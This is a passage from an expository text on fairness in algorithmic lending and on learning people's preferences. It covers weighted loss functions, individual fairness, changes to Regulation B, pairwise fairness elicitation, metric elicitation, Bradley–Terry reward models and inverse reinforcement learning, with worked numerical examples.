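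The lender has to choose all of these numbers. The a weights set how bad it is to refuse a good payer relative to approving a defaulter. With the $500 gain and $4,500 loss used earlier, a lender would count approving a defaulter as nine times as bad as refusing a good payer, but the refused applicant might weigh them differently. The b weights determine which gaps count as unfair. Five groups form ten pairs, and each pair has two gaps, so there are 20 b weights.

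λ sets how the loss trades the false positive gap against the overall false positive rate. If the other weights are equal, narrowing the gap by one percentage point offsets a rise of λ ÷ (1 − λ) points in the overall rate. That is one point at λ = 0.5 and a quarter of a point at λ = 0.2.

The exchange can have results the lender never intended. With all four a and b weights set to one half, we can compare the system in the table with a version that refuses another 120 good payers in group B. The second system catches no more defaulters and helps nobody in group A, but it closes the gap, so it has the lower loss for any λ above about 0.38. The penalty falls as the gap closes, whether the lender treats one group better or the other worse. An optimiser might find a third system that beats both, but nothing in the loss function rules out the second.

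A lender can instead impose a hard limit, such as a gap below five points. This avoids setting an exchange rate, but someone still has to choose the limit. Setting λ to zero is also a choice, because it gives fairness no weight. Hiranandani and colleagues propose recovering the weights from people's comparisons of systems, which does not settle whose comparisons to use.

People who see only a fairness score may not know what choices went into it. Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard that rates a job-recommendation system on four fairness metrics and combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user sets. One screen shows a score of 87 per cent for people aged 18 to 33. If the user changes the weights, the score can change even though the system has treated everyone exactly as before.

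### Treating similar people similarly

Group averages can also look fair while individuals get arbitrary treatment. Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, and they turn it into a mathematical condition. A metric d gives the distance between any two applicants, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The system M assigns each applicant a probability of each outcome. For every pair of applicants x and y, it must satisfy:

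D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a decision to approve or refuse, it is the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 65 and 75 per cent. This is a Lipschitz condition, which means that a small change in the input can produce only a small change in the output.

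The condition rules out some ordinary practices, such as strict cut-offs. A lender that approves everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying will accept an applicant at 90.1 per cent and refuse one at 89.9, although almost any sensible metric would place them close together. To comply, the lender would have to increase the chance of approval gradually as the chance of repayment rises, which means deciding some cases partly by lottery. Some applicants might find that less fair than a clear cut-off.

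Dwork and colleagues keep the lender's loss function and look for the approval chances that minimise it while meeting the condition for every pair of applicants. Computers can solve this problem efficiently, and a solution always exists because giving everyone the same chance meets the condition. The difficulty is in the metric d, which the method takes as given even though it contains almost all the moral content of the rule. If every distance is 0, the lender must treat all applicants identically, and if every distance is 1, the condition doesn't restrict the lender at all.

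Suppose two loan applicants have the same income and debts, but one went bankrupt nine years ago in a divorce. Someone who believes in second chances might set the distance between them at 0.05, while a cautious lender might set it at 0.6. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) raises the same problem in hiring, where an employer has to decide how far a bachelor's degree is from a master's when both candidates have a year of experience. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is among the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also point out that credit scores already serve as a rough metric in lending.

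Individual fairness doesn't settle the conflict between groups either. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest difference in approval rates their condition allows between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to make that group match the other. If the metric puts two groups 0.3 apart, a lender could approve 80 per cent of one and 50 per cent of the other and still comply. Anyone who objects to that result has to change the metric or add a group rule.

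### When there may be no short formula

People who cannot write down a similarity metric may still be able to judge how similar two particular applicants are. But 10,000 applicants form almost 50 million pairs, so experts could score only a small sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no such sample can guarantee individual fairness. Any pair the experts haven't scored might be one they would have called identical, so without further assumptions, the only safe course is to treat everyone the same. The paper proposes a weaker guarantee that a sample can support.

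A formula for similarity would cover the pairs of applicants that experts haven't compared, but experts may not have one. A loan officer could judge the bankrupt applicant similar to the other one because of the divorce, the nine years of paid bills and something in how those two facts fit together. Her standard of similarity would then be tacit, and she couldn't fully write it down as a formula.

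This premise is the least certain of the four. The conflict between group formulas has been proved mathematically, but the evidence for tacit judgements of fairness is indirect. The measurements of how much written criteria miss come from judgements of texts such as stories and code changes, and some of what they miss may be criteria that nobody has found yet. A model trained on the officer's verdicts would also be a formula, though a very long one. An optimiser could use it, but applicants couldn't read it and dispute it as they can a requirement for equal false positive rates.

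### The case for writing a rule down anyway

An explicit rule lets outsiders check a system. Dwork and colleagues note that auditors can use their condition to certify a system as fair or to detect unfairness, even if the system itself never had the relevant facts. The researchers who studied the hospital algorithm ran such a check when they tested whether the same score meant the same level of illness for Black and White patients, which is a form of calibration.

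Formulas also give people something definite to dispute. ProPublica stated what it had measured and released its data, so Northpointe could respond with a different measure and Chouldechova could check both. If ProPublica had only called COMPAS unfair and Northpointe had only denied it, there would have been no specific claim to test.

The conflict between the formulas shows that better engineering could not have ended the COMPAS dispute, and that the two sides disagreed about which mistakes matter most. The identity also shows how much of a gap between groups follows from their different base rates. A regulator who understands it will not demand both equal precision and equal error rates from the same lender.

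Numerical rules are also easier to enforce. One metric on Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard divides a group's success rate by that of the most favoured group, and they report that people typically treat a value below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The lender in the table approves 50 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, so its ratio of 0.625 would fail this test. Anyone with the approval figures, including an applicant's lawyer, could calculate the ratio. But because the ratio depends only on approval rates, a lender could pass by approving the wrong people.

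But people can contest a formula only if they understand it. Verheyden and colleagues tested their dashboard on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median score on a test of the metrics and the dashboard was only 43.2 per cent afterwards, up from 39.6 per cent before. Participants' confidence in their understanding was also a poor guide to their scores.

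### A legal duty without a formula

The law already requires lenders to be fair in some respects, but the main duty in US law contains no formula, threshold or measure of similarity. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 so that lenders would "make credit available with fairness, impartiality, and without discrimination". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) prohibits lenders from treating an applicant worse at any stage of a loan because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The Act also protects people who receive public assistance or who have exercised certain consumer rights.

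Until 2026, Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", the disparate-impact standard from court decisions about employment. It covered neutral-looking practices that hurt a protected group disproportionately and had no legitimate justification. This standard is closer to the group formulas, but the regulation didn't specify how large a difference had to be. According to the amended text, the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes it.

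On this reading, the gap between groups A and B would not break the Act by itself, however large it was. A violation would depend on why the lender treats people as it does, and a loss function calculated from predictions and repayments contains no information about that. The regulation's rules on inputs would be the easiest for a program to check. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants, but may not use any other protected characteristic as a variable. The hospital algorithm would have passed such a test.

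The CFPB argued that the effects test could push lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies, to avoid liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed on 29 October 2026 to overturn the change. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

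New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

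## Learning fairness from people's judgements

People who cannot define fairness can often still judge particular cases. A loan officer may be sure that one applicant deserves at least as good a chance as another, or that one lending system makes more acceptable mistakes than another, without having a rule for either judgement. Researchers have developed methods that elicit people's preferences through both kinds of pairwise comparison. The officer's comparisons of applicants are used to limit what a lending system may do, and her comparisons of systems are used to set the weights in its loss function.

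### Four answers about two people

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, argue that people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can point to fair and unfair cases. In their example, an umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange in the 2018 US Open final, and another player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse and not been penalised. Blake compared her treatment with his own and concluded that she should have had at least as much leniency, but he didn't offer a rule for umpires to follow.

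A lender using this method shows a judge the records of two applicants, A and B, and the judge picks one of four answers:

- The lender must treat A and B the same.
- The lender must treat A at least as well as B.
- The lender must treat B at least as well as A.
- The lender may treat them differently, in either direction.

"Treat" refers to the chance of approval, p. The first answer becomes two constraints, p(A) ≥ p(B) and p(B) ≥ p(A), which can both hold only if the chances are equal. The second becomes one constraint, p(A) ≥ p(B). The last adds no constraint.

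The judge doesn't have to say how far apart two applicants are, as a similarity metric would require. Ordered answers can also express one-sided requirements, which a distance can't. For example, a judge can require that someone who went bankrupt nine years ago in a divorce be treated at least as well as someone who missed three payments last year, while leaving the lender free to treat the first applicant better.

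The judge also does not say who should get a loan. Jung and colleagues regard that as a matter of justice, not fairness, and illustrate the difference with a remark by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. After protests at Columbia University in the 1960s, he reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. By the same logic, a lender that refuses every applicant meets every fairness constraint. The method avoids that outcome only because it also tries to predict repayment accurately.

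### How much unfairness the lender may keep

Meeting every constraint exactly is usually too demanding, so the method relaxes them with two settings. The first, γ (gamma), is the largest gap the lender may leave in any pair without penalty. The second, η (eta), caps the average amount by which gaps exceed γ, with each pair weighted by the share of judges who asked for that constraint.

Let w(i, j) be the share of judges who want applicant i treated at least as well as applicant j, and let N be the number of ordered pairs that the judges saw. The method then solves this problem:

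minimise the share of wrong predictions, subject to

p(j) − p(i) ≤ γ + α(i, j) for every pair, and

the sum of w(i, j) × α(i, j), divided by N, ≤ η

Here α(i, j), which cannot be negative, is the excess for one pair.

Suppose ten judges look at three applicants, who form six ordered pairs. The lender's model gives Ana a 50 per cent chance of approval, Ben 80 per cent and Cara 65 per cent, and γ is 0.10. Six judges want Ana treated at least as well as Ben. The gap between them is 0.30, which exceeds γ by 0.20, and weighting this excess by the share of judges, 0.6, gives 0.12. Nine judges want Cara treated at least as well as Ben. That gap is 0.15, so the excess is 0.05 and the weighted figure is 0.045. If no judge asked for any other constraint, the average over the six pairs is (0.12 + 0.045) ÷ 6 = 0.0275, which exceeds a limit of η = 0.02.

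The lender could comply by raising Ana's chance to 60 per cent, which lowers the average to 0.0175. Ana would still be 20 points behind Ben, although most of the judges wanted her to do at least as well. With thousands of pairs, a serious violation against one person would barely move the average. Setting η to zero prevents this, because then every gap that any judge objected to must be no larger than γ.

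### A game between two programs

Jung and colleagues solve the problem by treating it as a game. One player sets penalties for unfairness, and the other trains a classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "refuse". Each round has three steps:

1. The first player sets a penalty for each ordered pair and one for exceeding the overall limit η.
2. The second player trains the classifier that makes the sum of errors and penalties as small as possible. If Ben is too far ahead of Ana, the penalty makes approving Ben more expensive and approving Ana cheaper. The second player also decides which pairs should use up the allowance for excess gaps.
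3. The first player raises the penalties on constraints that the classifier still breaks and eases them where there is room to spare.

The final system decides each case with a classifier drawn at random from those produced in all the rounds. If 600 of 1,000 classifiers would approve Ana, her chance of approval is 60 per cent.

The paper proves that this process gets within 2ν of the lowest possible error rate after T rounds, where

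T = ((2 × C₁ × √ln n + C₂) ÷ ν)²

The number of people in the data is n, and C₁ and C₂ are caps on the pair penalties and the overall penalty. With n = 5,829, both caps at 10 and ν = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 1.9 million rounds to come within 10 percentage points of the best error rate, and even then a gap may exceed its limit by 0.11. The guarantee also assumes that the second player finds the best classifier every time, which no known method can do quickly in the worst case. In practice the researchers used a faster approximate method, and a typical run settled after 1,000 rounds.

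A second theorem covers people the judges never saw. If the sample of people and judged pairs is large enough, the average violation among new people will be close to the average in the sample. The theorem gives no such assurance about any particular new pair.

### What 43 students asked for

To try the method on real judgements, Jung and colleagues recruited 43 undergraduates. They used 5,829 of the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute, and 46 per cent of the defendants in these records were arrested again within two years. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, with their age, sex, race, criminal history and the severity of the current charge, but not whether they had reoffended. The researchers gave no guidance on what fairness means, so a student who thought that the police watch minorities more closely could discount minorities' arrest records.

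The students said only whether a system should treat the two defendants equally, so the study did not test the ordered answers that the framework also allows. The algorithm then ran separately on each student's constraints, with η at 0 and γ varying from 0 to 1.

Meeting some students' demands reduced accuracy far more than meeting others'. For some, the algorithm could remove much of the unfairness with only a slight rise in errors. For others, errors rose at a steady rate as unfairness fell, which is the worst possible case. With γ at 0.3, error rates ranged from 0.32, the model's best without constraints, to 0.5. The 0.5 figure is odd, because predicting that nobody will reoffend treats everyone equally and is wrong only 46 per cent of the time. Either the figure was rounded up or the algorithm missed a better solution.

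Students who set more constraints tended to get higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.69. But among students with about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points. The number of constraints that demanded equal treatment for a defendant who reoffended and one who did not predicted the error rate less well, with a correlation of 0.49. This is surprising because a system that gives both defendants the same label must get one of them wrong, which makes such pairs a natural explanation for the variation.

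The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints, as if the students formed a panel, and let the algorithm choose which ones to break. It could reach the lowest error rate while breaking the average constraint by about 25 per cent. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty, which the paper's introduction calls "a small fraction". But a quarter of 1,432 is about 360 constraints, and the algorithm could also produce a 25 per cent average by partly breaking a larger number.

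Enforcing the students' judgements also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between white and Black defendants, which ProPublica had criticised. This tendency was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

Jung and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say that they should not guide changes to COMPAS. The students were not defendants, and the study does not show that defendants would give similar answers. The researchers also measured errors and violations on the same records they used for training. The theorem suggests that the pattern would carry over to new defendants with enough data, but the researchers did not test this.

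### Finding an error cost by comparing systems

The pairwise method counts a wrongful refusal the same as a missed default. Another line of research tries to learn how bad each kind of mistake is. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) calls this metric elicitation, where the metric is the formula a person would use to score a whole system. Its example is a doctor who knows that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm but has never quantified how much worse.

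For a lender, the formula is

score = m₁ × (share of applicants who are refused defaulters) + m₂ × (share who are approved good payers)

Only the ratio of m₁ to m₂ matters, because doubling both doesn't change any comparison. A single angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees can therefore represent both weights, with m₁ = cos θ and m₂ = sin θ. Each angle has a best system, which refuses everyone whose probability of default exceeds m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂). The method shows the person these best systems, one pair at a time, and uses the answers to narrow the range of possible angles.

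Suppose a loan officer feels that approving a defaulter is three times as bad as refusing a good payer, though she couldn't state the number. Her angle is 18.4 degrees, and her ideal system refuses anyone with more than a 25 per cent risk of default. If we also assume, for simplicity, that applicants' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, she always prefers the system with a cut-off closer to 25 per cent.

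At each step, the search picks five evenly spaced angles. She compares each pair of neighbouring systems, which takes four questions, and the search keeps the half of the range around her favourite.

| Step | Cut-offs of the five systems | Her favourite | How many times worse a missed default could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 29%, 50%, 71%, 100% | 29% | 1 or more |
| 2 | 0%, 17%, 29%, 40%, 50% | 29% | 1.5 to 5.0 |
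| 3 | 17%, 23%, 29%, 35%, 40% | 23% | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| 4 | 17%, 20%, 23%, 26%, 29% | 26% | 2.4 to 3.3 |

In one question from the first step, she chooses between the 29 per cent and 50 per cent cut-offs. With 1,000 applicants, the first system approves 43 defaulters and refuses 250 good payers, while the second makes 125 mistakes of each kind. She counts approving a defaulter as three times as bad as refusing a good payer, so the weighted total of mistakes is 379 for the first system and 500 for the second, and she picks the first.

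After 16 questions, the search has narrowed the ratio to between 2.4 and 3.3. Each further halving of the range takes four more questions, so the number of questions grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the width of the final range in radians. Reaching a width of 0.02 radians, just over one degree, takes 28 questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least this fast for any method.

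The efficiency depends on reliable answers. The proofs assume that the officer makes mistakes only when two systems score almost equally by her own standard. If she mistakenly chose the 50 per cent cut-off over the 29 per cent one just once in the first step, the search would keep only ratios between 0.4 and 2.4, and no later answer could return it to a ratio of three.

### Adding the fairness weights

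In a 2020 paper, Hiranandani and colleagues extend the search to the loss function described earlier, which also penalises gaps between groups. For two groups, the unknowns are the weights on false positives and false negatives (a₁ and a₂), the weights on the gaps in those two error rates (b₁ and b₂), and the trade-off λ between errors and gaps. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, which makes it harder to search because the slope changes direction when one group's error rate overtakes the other's. The method avoids this by choosing questions in which the direction of every gap is known in advance.

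It first recovers the error costs, using questions in which each system has the same error rates for both groups. The gaps are then zero, so only a₁ and a₂ affect the answer. The search works much as it does in the table.

The next step is to find the fairness weights. The person first compares systems that refuse everyone in group B and differ only in how they treat group A. Group B's false positive rate is 100 per cent in these systems, so wrongly refusing more people in group A adds errors but narrows the gap between the groups. How readily the person accepts this trade-off depends on both a₁ and b₁. In a second round, the person compares systems that approve everyone in group B, where the same change widens the gap. Since the weights on errors are already known, the two rounds together determine the ratio of b₁ to b₂.

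The last search finds λ. Group B now gets decisions by coin flip, and the systems differ in how badly they treat group A.

The questions are strange because they involve unrealistic systems. No lender would run a system that refuses an entire group, and in the search for λ, both error rates in group A are at least as high as a coin flip would produce. An officer may have sensible views about realistic systems but no settled view about these, yet the method assumes that she applies the same weights to both.

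The number of comparisons could also be a problem. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the formulas give about 550 for two groups and a yes-or-no decision, and about 3,600 for five groups. A lender with two groups could reduce this to about 80 by searching once, at a coarser precision of 0.05. The general procedure repeats each search four times, which seems unnecessary when there is only one angle to find.

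The experiments used simulated respondents. For each combination of two to five possible outcomes and two to five groups, the researchers generated 100 random sets of weights, had a program answer questions using each set, and recovered weights close to the originals. They then used the weights to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. The recovered weights gave almost the same order as the true ones, and standard choices such as equal weights did worse. The simulated respondents followed exactly the formula that the method assumes, so the experiments did not test whether people follow it.

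### Ten people and a cancer test

In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, Hiranandani (2021) tried the simpler search, without groups, on ten people with some experience in machine learning or biomedical research. The participants compared pairs of computer systems for diagnosing breast cancer. Charts showed how many of 100 patients each system labelled correctly and incorrectly, and the search chose each new pair based on the previous answers.

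The recovered weights varied widely. For one participant a missed cancer was about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, while for two others it was about 31 times as bad. Each participant then judged 15 random pairs of systems as a check on the weights. The weights predicted between 73 and 100 per cent of each person's choices, and about 91 per cent on average.

Hiranandani points out that these figures lack a baseline. In some of the random pairs, one system may have been better on both kinds of error, and any sensible weights would have predicted those choices. A rule such as "choose the system that misses fewer cancers" might also have done well, since most participants said they leaned towards fewer missed cancers.

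### What each method assumes about the person

Metric elicitation assumes that a person's preferences already follow a formula of a particular shape. In the version with groups, the loss must rise linearly with the gap between them, so widening a gap from 1 point to 2 matters exactly as much as widening it from 20 to 21. A linear formula can't represent a loan officer who barely minds small gaps but finds large ones intolerable, although Hiranandani extends the method to some nonlinear formulas. The method also assumes that the person cares only about error rates, so two systems with identical rates count as equally good, even if one refuses people for reasons the officer would find outrageous.

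Jung and colleagues assume much less, since a judge's answers need not follow any formula or agree with one another. A judge could say that Ana should do at least as well as Ben, Ben as well as Cara, and Cara as well as Ana, and the system could comply by treating all three the same. Different judges can also contradict each other, in which case each answer is weighted by the share of judges who gave it, though how to combine people who disagree is a separate problem. This suits tacit preferences because a judge only has to recognise cases.

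It also means that the method cannot detect bad answers. If a student answers out of boredom, that answer becomes a constraint like any other. Metric elicitation has the same problem, because a search based on random answers still ends with a precise-looking number. Neither the students nor the ten participants in the cancer study were asked the same question twice to check whether their preferences were stable.

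Metric elicitation produces a few numbers that a lender could publish, an applicant could dispute, and another lender could reuse in a similar context. The pairwise method produces a trained system and a long list of judgements, but no short statement of what the judges wanted. Both methods deal only with who gets approved, so an officer could not use either to object to demeaning refusal letters.

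### Linking people who are equally deserving

A third approach collects only judgements about which people deserve the same treatment. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) stores these judgements in a fairness graph, which links two people if someone considers them equally deserving. The method then converts each person's record into a set of numbers that keeps similar records close together and pulls linked people closer. Any ordinary model can train on these numbers, and the method needs no judgements about new applicants.

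When judges find it hard to compare members of different groups, they can rank each group separately. The method then links people at the same level, such as the top tenth of each group. This makes the judges' task easier, but it assumes that the top tenths are equally deserving even if the groups' base rates differ. Many people would dispute that assumption, and the judges have no chance to do so.

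The method can work with few judgements. In a test that predicted which American communities were violent, the full graph produced consistent predictions for linked communities 68 per cent of the time, and a graph built from only 10 per cent of the labels did so 59 per cent of the time. But the evidence that the method captures human ideas of fairness is weak. The links between communities came from residents' ratings of crime and safety on a review website, which are opinions about neighbourhoods, not fair treatment. In a second test, on COMPAS records, the rankings came from the tool's own risk scores, although the abstract describes both datasets as using human judgements. Lahoti and colleagues also assumed broad agreement among judges and acknowledge that the method would lose its advantages without it.

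### Do people understand what they are comparing?

All these methods depend on people understanding their options, and there is good reason to doubt that they always do. The human-resources staff and job seekers who tested Verheyden and colleagues' fairness dashboard did poorly on questions about it even after using it. Someone who misreads a chart of error rates will still pick one of the two systems, and the search will treat that choice as a moral judgement.

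The usual display of error rates confuses people. Hiranandani describes research by Shen and colleagues, who interviewed 7 people and surveyed 102 about the standard table of correct and incorrect predictions. Participants struggled with the terms, which way to read the table, and what the quantities referred to. Shen and colleagues then tested four alternative designs on 483 people, who liked a flow chart best. The cancer study used that flow chart with a bar chart, but its participants were still uncomfortable with questions such as how likely a system was to miss cancer in a new patient who had it.

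A different response is to give people more control and more help. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, worked with 26 people who had no expertise in AI but could plausibly be given a credit rating. Each met a researcher in person and used a prototype built around a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. They chose which of the 20 features in the records, such as age or gender, the system should treat fairly, and ranked their choices by importance. They then matched each feature with a fairness metric and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept, thinking aloud as they worked.

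The participants' choices differed from common expert practice. Experts usually check a few legally protected features and apply the same metric to all of them. They often accept a gap of up to 10 percentage points between groups, or a success rate for one group that is at least 80 per cent of another's. The participants wanted to protect many features that no discrimination law covers, and they chose metrics to suit the context. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than the experts' norms, and some participants preferred to design their own fairness measures.

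These findings weaken the claim that lay people have no definite views on fairness metrics. They also show a limit of metric elicitation, which covers only groups that a developer has already chosen. An officer who cares most about how a system treats people with short job histories cannot express that concern by comparing its error rates for men and women. The pairwise method is better suited to finding such concerns, since a judge can consider anything in the two records.

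But people can have detailed views about fairness without understanding what those views would lead to. Someone who sets strict thresholds for several metrics and many features may be asking for an impossible system, because the leading metrics conflict whenever base rates differ between groups. The participants in Luo and colleagues' study also had a researcher beside them, which a lender surveying thousands of applicants online could not offer.

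Defenders of metric elicitation can reply that the alternatives are even harder for people. When Hiranandani asked the ten participants how many times worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, none could answer with full confidence, and they agreed that comparing two systems was easier. Developers have to use some ratio, and if nobody elicits one, they will guess it or weight the two errors equally by default. A ratio elicited through imperfect comparisons may well be closer to what people want. The reply would be stronger if the study had also tested how well the participants' own guesses predicted their choices, as Hiranandani recommends for future work.

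Jung and colleagues avoid the difficulty with error rates by asking students to compare people, which most of us have long practice in doing. But the students decided whether two defendants deserved equal treatment before the algorithm had run, so they could not see how many more mistakes their answers would cause among the other defendants. If they had seen this, some might have kept every constraint their answers created, and others might have dropped the few that caused the most mistakes.

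## Learning preferences from choices and their traces

Asking people to judge applicants or lending systems takes time, and they may have no experience of the cases they are judging. But many people have already left a record of what they want. Loan officers have approved some applicants and refused others, borrowers have picked one loan over another, and chatbot users have copied some answers and complained about others. They did these things for their own reasons, not to teach a system. To use such behaviour as evidence, a system needs a model of how preferences lead to actions.

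### A formula for imperfect choice

If a system assumed that people always choose what they value most, a single slip would mislead it. A borrower who once overlooked a cheaper loan would look like someone who prefers to pay more. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option grows with the exponential of its value:

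P(a) = exp(β × r(a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × r(c)) over every option c)

Here r(a) is how much the person values option a, and β (beta) measures how reliably they pick the option they value most. If three loans are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a borrower and β is 1, the borrower picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. The best loan's share rises to 95 per cent if β is 3, and the borrower chooses at random if β is 0.

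Economists derive the same formula from random utility models by assuming that the random part of each option's value follows an extreme value distribution. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead starts with a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, and shows that the formula describes this person's choices while assuming as little else as possible. The lower the average value the person accepts, the lower β is.

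Both derivations treat mistakes as random, and the formula makes worse mistakes less likely. It doesn't describe someone who always underestimates late fees, because that person will make the same expensive mistake every time.

### From two options to a reward model

When there are only two options, a and b, the formula becomes

P(a over b) = exp(β × r(a)) ÷ (exp(β × r(a)) + exp(β × r(b)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(a)) gives

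P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (r(a) − r(b))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which developers of language models commonly use to train reward models. They set β to 1 and use the reward model's scores as the values. If the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5, the gap of 1.5 implies that a rater will prefer the first answer 82 per cent of the time. The training loss is again the logarithmic loss, −ln(P), where P is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the rater preferred the first answer and 1.70 if they preferred the second. The optimiser adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the comparisons.

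The probability depends only on the gap between two values, so adding 10 to every value changes nothing, and a value of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every value while halving β also changes nothing. If a person chooses the first of two options 75 per cent of the time, the gap between their values is about 1.1 when β is 1, but the same choices would fit a gap of about 2.2 and a less reliable chooser, with a β of 0.5.

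### Choices that unfold over time

Some actions make sense only because of what they lead to. A loan officer may spend twenty minutes phoning an applicant's employer. A system that used only data from the call might infer that she enjoys phone calls, when she actually wants to avoid refusing someone who would have repaid.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for such cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total reward. The inverse method, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The value of an action in a given situation now includes its consequences:

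Q(situation, action) = r(situation, action) + k × (average value of the next situation)

The discount factor k, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A common version of the method puts Q in place of r in the noisy-choice formula and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Start with a guess at the reward function.
2. Calculate how a person with that reward function would probably behave.
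3. Compare the result with what the person did.
4. Change the reward function to make the recorded behaviour more probable, and return to step 2.

The second step takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem for every new guess. If ten features describe a situation and each can take ten values, there are ten billion situations to consider. Large applications therefore use neural networks to approximate the answer.

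Economists developed nearly the same method independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions and find that they share the choice formula and a basic weakness: several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. They also explain why one would infer a reward function instead of copying what people do. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past behaviour alone shows little about how people would respond to a lower tax. Economists estimated what car owners wanted and could then simulate their choices under tax rates Denmark had never tried.

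According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application is in Google Maps. Researchers there used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The trips reflected how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, trade-offs that few travellers could have put into numbers.

### One formula for many kinds of behaviour

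Jeon and colleagues argue that the noisy-choice formula applies to far more than behaviour that is obviously a choice. To use it, a researcher has to specify what else the person could have done and how each option maps to outcomes that a reward function can score. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping the grounding. Their examples involve a robot crossing a room with a rug.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the choice stands for |
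|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two routes | Pick the other route | The chosen route |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | The demonstrated route |
| Pushes the robot aside | Push it by any other amount or in another direction | The robot's planned route, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it on | The robot's route so far, followed by standing still |
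| Says "avoid the rug" | Give any other instruction | All routes that avoid the rug, each equally likely |
| Leaves the room in a certain state | Leave it in any other state | All past behaviour that ends in that state, each equally likely |

Suppose a person can switch off a robot, and the robot considers it equally likely that the rest of its plan is worth 2 more or 2 less to the person than standing still. With β at 1, the person would press the switch 12 per cent of the time if the plan is better than standing still and 88 per cent of the time if it is worse. One press therefore raises the probability that the plan is worse from 50 to 88 per cent. If the person also stops a second, similar plan, the probability rises to 98 per cent. Different kinds of evidence can be combined in the same way, by multiplying their probabilities under each possibility, as long as the choices are independent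 of one another given the person's preferences.

To infer preferences from a choice, a system also needs to know the alternatives. A robot can obey the instruction "do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "stand still". If a borrower has only one lender in town, the formula gives that lender a probability of 1 whatever the borrower wants, so the choice reveals nothing about his preferences. If the system wrongly assumes he chose from twenty lenders, it will conclude that he likes this one's high interest rate.

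Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher can be wrong about which options a person had in mind, because nobody observes them. They also acknowledge that a robot with a bad model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Their unification is also looser than the table suggests, because they had to modify some earlier methods to make them fit.

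*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot learns more about a partner's preferences by treating their ordinary work as evidence. A robot passed ingredients to a person who was making pizzas. The person could press buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions, and the robot also applied the noisy-choice formula to the person's own actions. In simulations, the error in the inferred preferences was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.15 with both. The error grew when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions.

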